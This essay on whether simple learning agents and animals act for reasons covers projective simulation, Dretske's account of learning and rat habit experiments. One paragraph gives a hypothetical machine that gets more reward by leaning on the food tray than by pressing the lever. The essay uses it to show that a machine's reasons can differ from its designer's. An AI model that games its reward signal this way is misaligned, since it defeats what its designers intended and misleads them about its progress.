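In Müller and Briegel's example, a cat sits on the floor beside a sunny desk where her owner is typing. The cat is about to either jump onto the desk or walk away.

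The scene always activates her memory of the warmth of a sunny patch on the desk. That memory leads either to jumping or to a memory of her owner giving her attention when she disturbed his typing. The memory of attention leads either to jumping or to a memory of her owner brushing her off the desk. The memory of being brushed off leads either to walking away or back to the memory of warmth, which they interpret as reconsidering. To keep the calculation simple, they give each alternative a probability of 1/2.

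| Path from the scene | Steps | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| warmth → jump | 2 | 0.5 |
| warmth → attention → jump | 3 | 0.25 |
| warmth → attention → brushed off → walk away | 4 | 0.125 |
| warmth → attention → brushed off → warmth → jump | 5 | 0.0625 |

The steps include the first hop, from the scene to the memory of warmth. A path can be any length, since the cat can keep going round the loop, but each extra lap is less likely.

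On any one lap, she jumps with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4, walks away with probability 1/8, and returns to the memory of warmth with probability 1/8. If she returns, her chances are the same as before. Her total probability J of jumping therefore satisfies

J = 3/4 + J/8

which gives J = 6/7. The probability that she walks away is 1/7. Her average deliberation takes 2 × 0.5 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.125 + … = 3 steps. It takes about 2.76 steps when she jumps and 4.43 when she walks away, because she has to get as far as the bad memory first.

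We can also tell from the path which reason she acted on. Müller and Briegel hold that an agent acts on the consideration that was active immediately before the action. Her 6/7 chance of jumping is the sum of a 4/7 chance of jumping from the memory of warmth and a 2/7 chance from the memory of attention. So she makes two-thirds of her jumps for the warmth and one-third for the attention, even though they all look the same to her owner. Davidson wanted a causal connection to supply this kind of fact. Müller and Briegel's rule is a little too strict, though, because a cat who remembers first the warmth and then the attention might well jump for both.

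The example doesn't illustrate how a cat's history shapes her considerations, because its weights are all equal, as they are in a network that hasn't learned anything yet. This cat jumps six times as often as she walks away only because of how her memories are connected. Two of the three lead to jumping, and the one that leads to walking away comes last. As Müller and Briegel point out, if the cat had often received rewards for jumping, the link from attention to jumping would be much stronger than the link from attention to being brushed off.

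### The replay argument

An argument by the philosopher Peter van Inwagen seems to show that an undetermined act can't really be the agent's own. Suppose Alice has to choose between lying and telling the truth, nothing determines which she will do, and she tells the truth. If we wound the world back to a moment before her choice and replayed it a hundred times, she would lie in some replays and tell the truth in others, and the frequencies would give us a probability for each. Van Inwagen concludes that Alice's actual choice was just one result of a chance process, like a coin toss, so we can't give her credit for it.

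Müller and Briegel set aside the moral question and apply the argument to the cat. If we replayed her situation 700 times, she would jump in about 600 replays and walk away in about 100. If she walked away on the actual occasion, was that something she did, or just something that happened to her?

They agree that nothing fully explains why the cat walked away *rather than* jumped, since both were possible. But we can explain an event without explaining why it happened instead of something else. The cat walked away because she remembered being brushed off the desk. They make fun of the demand for a contrast with a joke about a mother who gives her son two ties and, when he next visits her wearing one, asks what was wrong with the other.

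They then argue that the replays only look like coin tosses because van Inwagen describes the scene and the action but leaves out everything in between. The cat goes through different considerations in the replays where she jumps than in those where she walks away, and in each case the action makes sense in light of the last consideration. Jumping and walking away are also not alternatives at a single moment. When the cat is remembering her owner's attention, the immediate alternative to jumping is remembering being brushed off, and she might still jump a few steps after that.

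Van Inwagen could answer by starting the replay later, at the moment when the cat is remembering her owner's attention. In half of the replays she jumps at once, and in the other half she goes on to remember being brushed off. There is only one hop, so the description leaves out no intermediate considerations, and her history is the same every time. Müller and Briegel can still say that the hop belongs to her, because her past experience shapes its probabilities. That is a good answer to someone who thinks the action came from nowhere, but it doesn't show that the cat has any control over which way the hop goes. Van Inwagen could say that this control is what is missing.

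Having a reason requires less than this. Even if the cat remembered only by luck that she had been brushed off, the brush-off could still be her reason for walking away. If a man happens to glance at a calendar, sees that it is his sister's birthday and rings her, the birthday is his reason for ringing, even though he thought of it only by luck.

### Does the randomness have to be real?

In 2018, Müller and Briegel argued only that free agency is compatible with indeterminism. They doubted that it is also compatible with determinism, but their argument didn't depend on that. Their 2025 open-access book, *Projective Simulation in Action*, goes further and presents quantum indeterminism as a key resource for both projective simulation and agency in general. It also discusses how to realise the model physically and extend it to quantum systems, and gives more attention to the fact that agents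 have bodies. According to the University of Konstanz's *Can a quantum system have agency?*, one of the book's questions is whether inanimate physical systems could literally act. Briegel and Müller still don't claim to have settled how human agency works.

The book also connects agency with QBism, an interpretation of quantum mechanics in which quantum probabilities are an agent's own expectations about the results of her actions. Such an expectation is much more like a belief than a hopping probability is.

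Whatever quantum indeterminism contributes to freedom, it seems to make little difference to whether clips can be reasons. We could run the cat's network on an ordinary computer, using a fixed formula to generate numbers that only look random. The simulated cat would go through the same kinds of memories, and rewards would change her weights in the same way. If being brushed off was her reason for walking away when the hops were truly random, it is hard to see why it would not be her reason in the simulation too.

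### A coin with the same odds

Suppose we replace the cat's network with a biased coin that lands heads six times in seven. She jumps on heads and walks away on tails. A record of her choices would look just like the original cat's.

Müller and Briegel compare a similar case to tossing a fair coin. If the cat jumps from the memories of warmth and attention with probability 0.245 each, and walks away from the memory of being brushed off with probability 0.755, she jumps about half the time overall. They deny that this is equivalent to a coin toss, because every run of the network follows a path of considerations shaped by her past, while a coin would break the link between her considerations and her action.

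This reply depends on what is inside the cat, but Dennett's criterion is how well we can predict her behaviour. If we see only whether she jumps or walks away, his account gives us no grounds to prefer the network to the coin. In both cases, we do best by predicting a jump every time, and mentioning the sunny patch doesn't help. This would not trouble Müller and Briegel, since they reject the idea that free agency depends only on which stance we take.

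But we can usually see more than the final choice. Suppose three steps have passed and the cat hasn't moved. If the network controls her, she must be remembering being brushed off. She will either walk away next, with probability 1/2, or return to the memory of warmth, from which she eventually jumps with probability 6/7. Her chance of jumping has dropped to 1/2 × 6/7 = 3/7, so we should bet on her walking away. If she were tossing the coin after a delay unrelated to the result, her chance of jumping would still be 6/7. Dennett can therefore prefer the network, because an observer who thinks the cat is hesitating over a bad memory makes better predictions than one who thinks she is tossing a coin.

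Learning separates the two even if we can't time her. An ordinary coin never learns, so we need to give the coin a fairer chance. Suppose the coin cat has two links leading straight from the scene, with a weight of 6 for jumping and 1 for walking away, and follows the same learning rule as the network cat, with no forgetting. Each cat walks away once, the network cat without going round the loop, and receives a reward of 1:

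- The coin cat's weights become 6 and 2, so her chance of jumping falls from 86% to 75%.
- The network cat used a link from each of her three memories, and each of those links now has a probability of 2/3. On any one lap, she jumps with probability 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/3 = 5/9 and returns to the memory of warmth with probability 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 4/27. Her total chance of jumping falls to (5/9) ÷ (23/27) = 15/23, or about 65%.

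Rewarding a jump always raises the coin cat's chance of jumping to 7/8. The network cat learns something different depending on which memory she was considering when she jumped. Her chance rises to 10/11 if she jumped straight from the memory of warmth, but only to 7/8 if she went on to the memory of attention and jumped from there.

Different starting weights could make the coin cat match one of these results, but two links can't produce two different responses to the same rewarded jump. To match the network in every case, we would have to add something that records the path, and we would gradually rebuild the network or write out an enormous table like Block's.

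So someone who takes a stance based on patterns in behaviour can favour the network over the coin once those patterns include timing and learning. Those patterns are evidence that the cat has several internal states arranged in a loop, but not that one of those states is about sunshine. An engineer with a diagram of the loop could make all the same predictions without knowing what any of the clips were supposed to be about.

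### What makes a clip about anything?

Müller and Briegel supply the labels on the cat's memories. If we relabelled the memory of being brushed off as a memory of a bird in the garden, the cat would walk away for a different reason, but every number in the example would stay the same. The transition probabilities therefore can't determine what her reasons are.

Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, uses the same model and states that it contains "no representation of reasons or intentions". He still thinks the model can have a rudimentary form of agency. On his view, an agent has to own the mechanism that produces its actions, and it comes to own that mechanism by learning, but it doesn't need to own reasons for its actions. He cites Anscombe's remark that a cat's movements can be intentional without the cat having explicit intentions or reasons.

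Some of this disagreement is about how much a reason requires. The cat's network contains only a clip of being brushed off and a link from it to walking away. Nothing in the network represents being brushed off *as* a consideration against jumping. Müller and Briegel can accept this, because they never claimed that the cat reflects on her considerations. But someone who acts for a motivating reason takes it to count in favour of the action. If all that corresponds to this in the cat is a link that could lead from any memory, then she takes the reason to favour the action only in a very weak sense.

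The labels in the invasion game have more support than those in the cat's network. Red arrows activate the red-arrow clip, so we can reasonably say that the clip is about red arrows. When a blue arrow also activates it and the defender makes the move it learned for red arrows, we can explain the move by saying that the blue arrow resembled a red one. We couldn't replace "red arrow" with "bird" in that explanation. The cat's network, as drawn, has only one percept, and nothing connects the third memory with an actual occasion when her owner brushed her off. A more complete model could include that connection.

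It would also have to explain how the memory of being brushed off came to favour walking away. In the version of the model that Mautner and colleagues describe, rewards can't be negative, so being brushed off the desk would count as a reward of zero, the same as if nothing had happened. The link to walking away would grow stronger only if walking away brought a reward of its own, so the bad experience alone couldn't strengthen it. A tag recording that her last jump went unrewarded would be more useful, because it could make her hold back from jumping again.

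Even a real memory of being brushed off counts against jumping only if it is likely to happen again. The basic model doesn't contain that prediction, though we naturally add it when we read the example. As Mautner and colleagues explain, the agent has no explicit model that predicts the next state or reward.

*Free Energy Projective Simulation (FEPS)* (Pazem, Krumm and colleagues, 2025) tests a later version, in which agents use the accuracy of their predictions to work out what ambiguous observations mean. In a timed-response task and a navigation task, these agents could find the best policy for reaching any observation the researchers chose as the target. If an agent adjusts a probability to improve its predictions, that probability can be right or wrong about what will happen next, like the estimating machine's 0.8. It is therefore a much better candidate for the belief half of a reason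 than a weight that only records which paths have led to rewards.

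## Does it matter that the probabilities were learned?

A machine has pressed a lever ten times, received food eight times and stored 0.8 as the probability that a press brings food. An engineer copies its memory into a new machine of the same design, which has never pressed anything. When the engineer puts the new machine in front of a similar lever, it presses the lever. If the first machine presses because food usually follows, does the second press for the same reason?

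If she copies only the 0.8, nothing in the new machine determines how far one more failure should lower it. That depends on the counts, because one more failure lowers an estimate based on 8 successes in 10 presses much further than one based on 800 in 1,000. So suppose she copies the counts too, along with the rule for updating them. The two machines will then respond in the same way to anything that happens, and they will differ only in their pasts.

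### Triggering and structuring causes

Fred Dretske argued in *Explaining Behavior* (1988) that learning matters because it is what allows the meaning of an internal state to help produce behaviour. Often, a thing's meaning plays no part in its effects. *Dretske and the causality of reasons* quotes his example of a soprano whose high notes may shatter a glass, though what she is singing about has nothing to do with it. If brain states move our limbs by their chemistry alone, what we believe could be just as irrelevant to what we do.

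Dretske's answer starts with the distinction between a triggering cause, which sets a process off, and a structuring cause, which explains why the trigger has that effect and not another. In *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, he gives the example of a computer mouse. Moving the mouse triggers the cursor to move, while the hardware and programming are the structuring causes. Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, describes a thermostat in the same terms. A drop in temperature triggers the heating, but the thermostat turns on the heater rather than the washing machine because somebody set it up that way.

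On Dretske's view, someone who asks for an agent's reasons wants a structuring cause. When a queen enters a room and a duke stands up, her entrance triggers his standing. His reasons have to explain why believing she has entered makes him stand.

Sandis says a robot's programming supplies the structuring causes of its behaviour and its surroundings supply the triggering causes. Both explain its behaviour, but that doesn't make either of them a reason for which it acts. A thermostat's wiring explains why it turns on the heater, but the thermostat doesn't act in the light of its wiring. Dretske hopes to show that beliefs and desires can be both the agent's reasons for acting and part of why it acts.

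### What learning recruits

For Dretske, an internal state indicates that a light is on if, under normal conditions, the state occurs only when the light is on. Learning can recruit the state, so that it causes some movement because of what it indicates. The state then has the function of indicating that the light is on. Because it can fail to perform that function, it can now be wrong, and Dretske counts it as a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* notes that some people call such a theory "teleosemantic" because it uses functions to determine what a state means.

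We can try this on the memory machine, which learns by strengthening links. We give it a light detector and let pressing bring food 80% of the time when the light is on and never when it is off. All links start with a weight of 1. After ten presses in each condition, the link from "light on" to "press" has a weight of 9, so the machine presses with probability 0.9 when the light is on. When the light is off, it still presses half the time.

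Suppose the detector had been broken, so that it switched between its two states at random. About four of the ten presses in each state would have brought food, and the machine would have ended up pressing with probability 5/6 in both. The machine is more likely to press in one state than in the other only because the working detector indicated the light.

So by Dretske's standards, the machine believes that the light is on. The 0.9 is the strength of the connection that the belief's content helps to explain, not the belief itself. *Structural Content* (Skokowski 2004) goes further, arguing that connections installed by learning carry content themselves, even though the agent never explicitly uses that content in its reasoning. If so, the connection could be an implicit belief that pressing brings a reward when the light is on.

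The estimating machine's 0.8 fits the account less well. It indicates only what happened in ten presses, which may have been a lucky run. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) restates Dretske's conditions so that the internal state only has to be correlated with something in the environment, which makes it easier for estimates to qualify. The second difficulty is that the designers decided before the first press that a high enough number would cause pressing. Learning changed the number but didn't give it control over the lever, so the structuring cause of that control is the designers' work, as with the thermostat.

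The copied memory machine has an even weaker claim to the belief. It presses at 0.9 when the light is on, but a file transfer connected its detector to pressing, and its own detector has never helped it get food. Dretske would deny that it has the belief. In 1993, as Butlin notes with surprise, he even concluded that genuine artificial intelligence is impossible, because intelligence has to come from learning and nothing artificial can be a product of learning. Yet *Explaining Behavior* mentions learning in networks of simple connected units.

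### Does the meaning arrive too late?

Ludwig thinks that Dretske's account can't give meaning the explanatory role Dretske wanted for it. The detector's state acquires its function only once it causes pressing, so the function can't have made it cause pressing. The earlier fact that the state indicated the light did that. A defender could say that we learn of this earlier fact by citing the meaning, but Ludwig asks why we shouldn't then just cite the earlier fact.

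He also objects that a belief isn't tied to one behaviour. If you believe that someone has insulted you, you might do nothing, answer back or plot their downfall, depending on what else you believe and want. Dretske's account explains only the movement for which learning recruited the state. If the machine later used its light detector to decide when to recharge its battery, its history of pressing wouldn't explain that use. The estimating machine's 0.8 is more flexible, because the machine can use it in a new calculation as soon as it has one. Both objections weaken Dretske's claim about explanation more than his claim that learning can give a state its content.

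### Learning as a way to gain control

Räz gives a different argument for why learning matters. He holds that an agent needs control over what it does and gains that control by learning. In the invasion game, a defender has to work out what an attacker's arrows mean. Räz doesn't count the defender's first move as an action, because the designers have set everything in that round except the random draw. After training, the transition probabilities are neither random nor chosen by the designers. He calls them simple "reasons", in quotation marks, and says they are the model's own. This is compatible with his claim that nothing in the model represents reasons, as long as something can serve as a reason without the model representing it as one.

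But dependence on the past isn't enough. Räz describes a rival defender that repeats a move after a reward and switches after a failure. If the attacker reverses the meaning of the arrows, this defender makes one mistake for each arrow and then plays perfectly, while a projective simulation defender can fall from over 90% success to under 10% and need many rounds to recover. Räz still denies that the rival is an agent, because its designers decided in advance what it would do after every possible history. He says that in a real learner, the mechanism that produces the action must itself be able to change.

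This distinction is hard to maintain, because the projective simulation defender also follows a fixed rule. Its designers could have used that rule to work out beforehand what probability any history of rewards would produce.

Räz has a better argument, based on what designers can't supply. He describes a maze of 54 cells in which the agent receives a reward only at the goal. Apart from the start and the goal, each cell could be open or walled, which allows 2⁵², or about 4.5 × 10¹⁵, layouts, too many for anyone to store a route for each. A projective simulation agent can find a route by letting recently used links "glow" and giving the brightest links the largest share of the reward. Its journeys shorten from several hundred steps to about 15, close to the minimum of 14. The designers supplied the learning method, but the agent had to find the route itself.

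But this makes the agent's control depend partly on what its designers happen to know. A designer who had studied that maze could have programmed the route in, and it would be odd if her studying the maze could deprive the machine of a reason.

On Räz's account, the copied memory machine hasn't earned control when it first presses, but it can earn it later. If its links lose 2% of their extra weight each round, about 13% of what it inherited will be left after a hundred rounds. By then its own rewards will account for most of its tendency to press. Räz describes designers gradually handing over control to an agent, and in this machine we can measure how much of the inheritance remains.

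### Learning that looks beyond the next answer

Butlin accepts that agency requires learning but thinks Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. His example is AlexNet, a 2012 system that sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. It was trained by supervised learning, receiving the correct answer after each attempt. Some pattern of activity inside it correlates with pictures of pandas, and training makes that pattern produce the label "panda" because of the correlation. AlexNet therefore meets Dretske's conditions, but it doesn't seem to be pursuing anything.

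Reinforcement learners meet the conditions too, and Butlin identifies two further differences. Their feedback doesn't include the right answer, and their actions affect what they face next. To do well, they have to learn which actions lead to situations where better rewards are available.

Suppose a machine in a corridor can take a crumb worth 0.2, which ends the round, or open a door to the room with the lever, which brings nothing immediately. One common method, Q-learning, stores an estimated value Q for each action in each state. After an action, it moves the estimate in the direction of an error:

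error = R + d × Q(best next action) − Q(action just taken)

R is the immediate reward, and d is a number a little below 1 that discounts later rewards. Once the machine has learned that pressing is worth 0.5, the error for opening the door, with d at 0.9, is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45. The value of opening the door climbs towards 0.45, and the machine comes to prefer the door to the crumb. It opens the door because that makes pressing possible. AlexNet couldn't learn to do this, because its answer to one picture has no effect on which picture comes next.

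Butlin holds that an agent must have learned its behaviour through a process sensitive to this instrumental value. That rules out our original lever machine, even though it learned its 0.8 for itself. Butlin says that systems that merely learn which of several options gives the most reward are not generally agents, because their choices don't change the state of the environment. The lever machine faces the same lever after every choice. The invasion game has the same structure, so he would apparently deny that the trained defender is an agent, though Räz accepts that it is. The maze agent has a much stronger claim to agency, because each step matters because of where it leads.

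Butlin also considers a system trained by supervised learning to copy everything a reinforcement learner does. He denies that this mimic is an agent, because instrumental value affected only how its training data was produced. He also denies that planners are agents when they use a model supplied by a programmer. But he accepts that a reinforcement learner is still an agent after engineers freeze it at the end of training, because the right kind of learning still explains what it does.

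### The copied machine and Swampman

Against Dretske, Dennett argued that design or evolution might connect a state to behaviour just as well as learning does. Butlin answers that without the learning requirement, thermostats would be agents, and so would the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer. He admits this answer is unsatisfying. It is especially unlikely to persuade Dennett, who already accepts thermostats as a limiting case of belief.

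Davidson imagined a more extreme case, in which lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and, by coincidence, turns it into an exact physical duplicate of him. If content depends on history, this Swampman has no beliefs when he walks out of the swamp, though he behaves exactly as Davidson would. Many people find that absurd. According to *Swampman, Etiology, and Content*, defenders of history-based theories reply that they are making an empirical claim about what representation is, so intuitions about the case shouldn't decide it. Butlin accepts the consequence that Swampman would not immediately be an agent.

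Ludwig offers a version that is harder to dismiss. If you became convinced that you had existed for only five minutes, you would still say that you opened the window because you wanted fresh air.

Another worry is that how a machine got its probabilities may not help explain what it does. Lalor (1997), in *It Is What You Think*, discusses this worry under the heading "Bricks from Hoboken". A brick from Hoboken breaks a window the same way as a similar brick from anywhere else. If the two lever machines differ only in where their numbers came from, that difference seems equally irrelevant to why they press the lever. But Lalor rejects the assumption that a state's causal powers depend only on its local physical make-up.

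The copied machine differs from a swamp machine because its counts depend on how a lever behaved, even though another machine pressed it. Suppose a swamp machine gets the counts 8 and 10 when stray radiation happens to hit a blank memory chip. Those counts would have been the same whatever any lever did. But if the original lever had delivered food only twice, the copied machine would have received 2 and 10, and it would not have pressed.

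Copying is also routine. A machine might save its memory every night and reload it in the morning, and nobody would say that it loses its reasons by doing so. It is hard to see why loading the same file into an identical body should matter more. But anyone who accepts that the copy has reasons because its behaviour traces back to learning will have trouble excluding Butlin's mimic, whose behaviour also traces back to learning.

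Dennett gives present use a larger role. He imagines a drinks machine built to accept American quarters. A quarter puts its coin detector into a certain state, and that state is an error when a worthless metal disc produces it. Someone then takes the machine to Panama, where a local coin produces the same state. If the new owners chose the machine because it detects that coin, the state now means that the local coin has arrived, and it is an error when an American quarter produces it, although nothing inside the machine has changed. Similarly, the copied 0.8 can be about the new lever because it now guides presses of that lever and will change with their results.

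For Dretske, Räz and Butlin, a history of learning is part of what makes a system a believer or an agent. On Dennett's approach, that history is mainly evidence. An observer who finds the numbers 8 and 10 in a machine's memory can't tell what they count. If she knows that the machine has pressed a lever ten times, she can make a good guess, but she could also find out by watching how a copy of the machine responds to its next few presses.

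The two approaches disagree most clearly when we compare a machine that learned its 0.8 probability and was then frozen with a copied machine that can still learn. If the lever breaks, the copied machine stops after 17 failures, while the frozen one keeps pressing forever. It is hard to believe that the frozen machine has the better claim to be pressing *because food follows*. Butlin could reply that he is explaining agency in general, not what it is to have a goal in mind. For reasons, though, it seems to matter more whether the machine can respond when the consideration stops being true than whether it discovered the consideration itself.

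### Whose reasons are they?

Both machines press because food adds 1 to their reward, and a designer chose that value. A critic can argue that the probability of food counts in favour of pressing only because the designer made it count, so the reasons are the designer's, not the machines'.

One reply is that every learner has to start with something it didn't learn. On Dretske's account, as Ludwig describes it, the basic desire for food is a tendency to form links between states and movements when those movements bring food. That tendency has to exist before it can form any links, and ours came from natural selection. Dennett makes a similar point with a person who wants to survive for centuries in a sleeping capsule and builds a robot to protect the capsule. The robot gets its purposes from the sleeper, but we also got ours from something else, a process that built us to preserve our genes,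 and we don't conclude that we have no reasons of our own.

The critic can answer that natural selection doesn't want anything, so our reasons can't belong to it, whereas the machine's designer has plans, so the machine's reasons could belong to the designer. But arranging someone's incentives doesn't make their reasons yours. A father who pays his daughter to revise her French wants her to speak it, while she may be revising only for the money.

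A machine's reasons can differ from its designer's in the same way. Suppose the designer measures food by the weight of the tray, and the machine discovers that it gets more reward by leaning on the tray than by pressing the lever. She has no reason to want it to lean on the tray, and she may never have imagined that it would. She made a heavier tray count as a reward, but the machine found out for itself that leaning makes the tray heavier.

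## How do we tell a reason from a habit?

A rat that has pressed a lever hundreds of times for sugar may still be pressing to get sugar, or the sight of the lever may now trigger the pressing whether or not the rat wants sugar. We can't tell which by watching, because the rat makes the same movements and gets sugar in both cases. Psychologists have developed experiments that distinguish the two, and we can run them on machines too.

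### A belief, a desire and a test for each

The psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson set the standard in *The Intentionality of Animal Action* (1990) and restated it in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995). Under this standard, we should explain an animal's action by its intentions only if experiments show that the action results from a rational interaction between a belief that the action causes a certain outcome and a desire for that outcome. This is close to Davidson's account of a primary reason, and it doesn't require language. Hurley, in *Making sense of animals*, similarly argues that animals can have reasons tied to particular contexts without full conceptual abilities.

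Outcome devaluation tests for the desire. Nelson (2006) describes the usual procedure in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*. The experimenter trains a rat to press a lever for food, then reduces its desire for the food, either by letting it eat its fill or by pairing the food with an injection that makes it ill. The experimenter then returns the rat to the lever, which no longer delivers anything, and counts its presses.

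The experimenter leaves the lever empty because, if it still delivered the food, a rat with a pure habit could learn on the spot that pressing now brings something nasty. Without deliveries, the rat can only combine its earlier knowledge that pressing brings this food with its new distaste for it. Any rat will eventually press less when nothing comes, so the experimenter compares this rat with rats that still like the food.

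Contingency degradation tests for the belief. The food stays as desirable as ever, but the experimenter weakens the link between pressing and food. *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* gives the standard measure of that link:

ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

If food follows 80% of presses and never comes otherwise, ΔP is 0.8. If the experimenter also gives free food 80% of the time when the rat doesn't press, ΔP falls to 0. Food still follows presses as often as before, but pressing no longer changes the chance of getting it. An omission schedule delivers food only when the rat doesn't press, which makes ΔP negative.

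The lever machines from earlier do not all pass. Suppose food drops in value from 1 to 0. The machine that estimates how often pressing brings food now calculates that a press is worth 0.8 × 0 − 0.3 = −0.3, and stops without pressing again. The machine with only a memory link from "lever" to "press" still presses nine times in ten. So does a machine that stored the value of pressing, 0.5, and discarded the numbers used to calculate it.

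But the estimating machine fails the other test. It keeps an estimate only for pressing, and its designers fixed the value of waiting at 0. If free food starts to follow 80% of its waits, waiting is worth 0.8 and pressing only 0.5, yet the machine keeps pressing. It needs a second estimate, of how often food comes when it waits. Until it has one, we can attribute to it only the belief that food follows pressing, which is weaker than the belief that pressing makes food more likely.

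### A hundred rewards or five hundred

Christopher Adams (1982) ran the classic experiment on rats. In Nelson's account, he trained them on a lever that delivered food at every press, and let them earn either 100 or 500 rewards. He then gave half the rats in each group an aversion to the food by making them ill after they ate it. The other half got a harmless injection and still liked the food.

When the lever delivered no food, the rats that had earned 100 rewards pressed significantly less if they now disliked the food than if they still liked it. The rats that had earned 500 pressed at similar rates whether or not they disliked it. Adams then made the lever deliver food again, and in both groups the rats with the aversion pressed less than those without it. So the heavily trained rats had also acquired the aversion, but it did not affect their pressing until pressing produced food again.

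In 1998, Dickinson and colleagues found the same pattern with the other test. Their rats earned either 120 or 360 food pellets on each of two levers. Then sugar solution began to arrive at random times, and pressing one of the levers delayed it. The rats with less training pressed that lever less, while those with more training treated the two levers alike.

Whether an action becomes a habit depends on more than repetition. In a further experiment, Adams made rats press as often as his 500-reward group while earning only 100 rewards. Rats that did this in two days still responded to devaluation, but rats that did it over ten days did not. Other researchers found that rats stayed sensitive to devaluation after long training if they had learned more than one response and more than one reward.

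The schedule on which the lever delivers food also matters. On a ratio schedule, each press has a fixed chance of producing food. On an interval schedule, food becomes available after some time has passed, and the next press collects it. *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior* (Perez and Dickinson, 2019) describes a 1983 experiment that made a press equally likely to produce food on both schedules. Devaluation reduced pressing only in the rats trained on the ratio schedule.

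Perez and Dickinson think that rats learn how their *rate* of pressing relates to the rate of food. Suppose a ratio schedule delivers a pellet for one in ten presses. A rat that doubles its pressing from 10 to 20 a minute doubles its food from 1 to 2 pellets a minute. For an interval schedule, they give food per minute as B/(tB + a), where B is the rate of pressing, t is the interval and a is a constant that depends on the experiment. If t and a are both 1, the same doubling raises the food only from 0.91 to 0.95 pellets a minute. A rat on that schedule has little evidence that pressing faster produces more food.

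The experimenters matched the chance that a press brings food across the two groups, but only one group pressed for the sake of the food. This makes it hard to identify the rat's belief with that single world transition probability. If Perez and Dickinson are right, the rat still learns a statistic about the world, but one that compares what happens at different rates of pressing.

### Can a belief explain the failures?

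The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff thought the criteria were too strict. According to Heyes and Dickinson, one of their objections is that nobody can test a belief in isolation. If a rat keeps pressing after devaluation, we can always keep attributing the belief to it and change some other assumption.

Heyes and Dickinson accept this and give an example. A researcher trains hungry rats to press a lever for sugar solution, then makes them thirsty instead. He expects their desire for the solution to change, but their pressing stays the same, so he concludes that it is a habit. That would be a mistake, because Dickinson and Dawson found that the switch from hunger to thirst changes rats' pressing only if they have previously had the solution and food pellets while thirsty. Rats without this experience have not had the chance to learn what the solution is worth to them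 when they are thirsty.

Heyes and Dickinson insist that some possible result must be able to make us give up the intentional explanation. People are quick to see intentions even in a sunflower turning towards the sun, and if no experiment can count against an intention, we learn nothing by attributing one. The same problem arises in Dennett's example of a lectern that is said to stay put because it wants to.

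Allen and Bekoff also suggested a specific belief that could explain why animals fail omission tests. In one experiment, chicks kept running towards a food bowl even though this made it move away. They still got food about 30% of the time, which was perhaps enough to sustain a belief that approaching works.

In reply, Heyes and Dickinson describe a pigeon that had learned that a small visual signal meant food, and pecked at it. They then withheld the food whenever it pecked. The bird eventually stopped pecking, so food followed the signal again, and the bird resumed pecking. It went through two full cycles in 40 trials. If occasional success had sustained a belief that pecking brought food, the pecking should have recovered after pecks that brought food, but it recovered after the bird had been fed for not pecking.

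One bird is not much evidence about pigeons in general, but its behavior shows why a belief that pecking brings food is the wrong explanation. The signal did predict food when the bird held back, and the bird may have registered that, so the case doesn't show that it represented nothing. But it showed no sign of a belief about what its own pecking did.

Allen and Bekoff also complained that the criteria ignore evolution. A bird's mental image of its prey, or a bee's map of its surroundings, might be about something even if the resulting behaviour fails both tests. Heyes and Dickinson ask how anyone could know this. They argue that evolution can fit behaviour to an animal's normal surroundings so well that it looks rational, and that the only way to tell is to put the animal where its usual behaviour no longer benefits it. This seems right as advice about evidence, and the same test would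 separate a motivating reason from one of Dennett's free-floating rationales.

### Choosing with and without a model

Computer scientists similarly distinguish model-based agents from model-free ones. A model-based agent uses a world model, its approximation of the world's transition probabilities, to predict where each action leads and work out what that outcome is worth now. A model-free agent chooses using only stored values or tendencies.

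In *Model-Based Influences on Humans' Choices and Striatal Prediction Errors* (2011), the neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw and colleagues devised a game in which a reason and a habit lead to different choices. Seventeen people each played 201 rounds. In each round, the player first chose between two symbols. One symbol led to a first pair of new symbols 70% of the time and to a second pair 30% of the time, and the other symbol did the reverse. The player then picked a symbol from the new pair and either won money or didn't. The chances of winning drifted slowly, so players always had something to learn.

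We can simplify the game to two actions, A and B, and two states, X and Y. A leads to X with probability 0.7 and to Y with probability 0.3, and B does the reverse. Both states start with a value of 0.2. An agent chooses A, lands in Y, the less likely state, and receives a reward of 1. If it moves its estimates halfway towards each new result, the value of Y rises from 0.2 to 0.6.

A model-based agent now calculates:

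value of A = 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.32

value of B = 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.48

It switches to B because B is the better way to get to Y. A simple model-free agent updates only the value of the action it took, so A's stored value rises from 0.2 to 0.6 by the same rule, B's stays at 0.2, and the agent repeats A.

Rounds in which a win follows a rare transition help distinguish the two methods. Model-free players should be more likely to repeat their first choice after any win, while model-based players should be more likely to repeat it after a win by the common route and less likely after a win by the rare one. Daw and colleagues found both effects: people tended to repeat winning choices, but how much depended on the route. When they fitted a mixture of the two methods to each person's choices, the typical player gave the model-based values a weight of about 0.4, where 1 would mean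 purely model-based. Signals in the striatum, a part of the brain involved in learning from reward, also reflected both methods.

These results make it hard to sort people into those who act for reasons and those who act from habit. If both sets of values influence a single choice, the thought that B usually leads to Y can partly explain why someone chose B.

A machine could also switch in just the right rounds of the game without storing anything about where A and B lead. It would only need the rule "after a win at X choose A, and after a win at Y choose B". To detect this, we could secretly swap the routes, let the agent watch a few transitions without any wins, and then let it choose. An agent with a model would take the new routes into account, while a machine with only the rule would keep following it. This kind of test works best when the agent has had no chance to practise the right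 answer.

### An agent that learns half the lesson

Some agents fall between the two. The successor representation stores, for each state, how often the agent expects to visit every other state later on, normally giving less weight to visits further in the future. If M(s, s′) is the expected number of visits to s′ after starting from s, and R(s′) is the reward there, then

value of s = sum over all s′ of M(s, s′) × R(s′)

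Suppose an agent can follow two paths, 1 → 3 → 5 and 2 → 4 → 6, where state 5 gives a reward of 10 and state 6 gives a reward of 1. If we ignore the discount for later visits, the agent stores that state 1 leads to one visit to state 5 and none to state 6, so state 1 is worth 10. By the same calculation, state 2 is worth 1.

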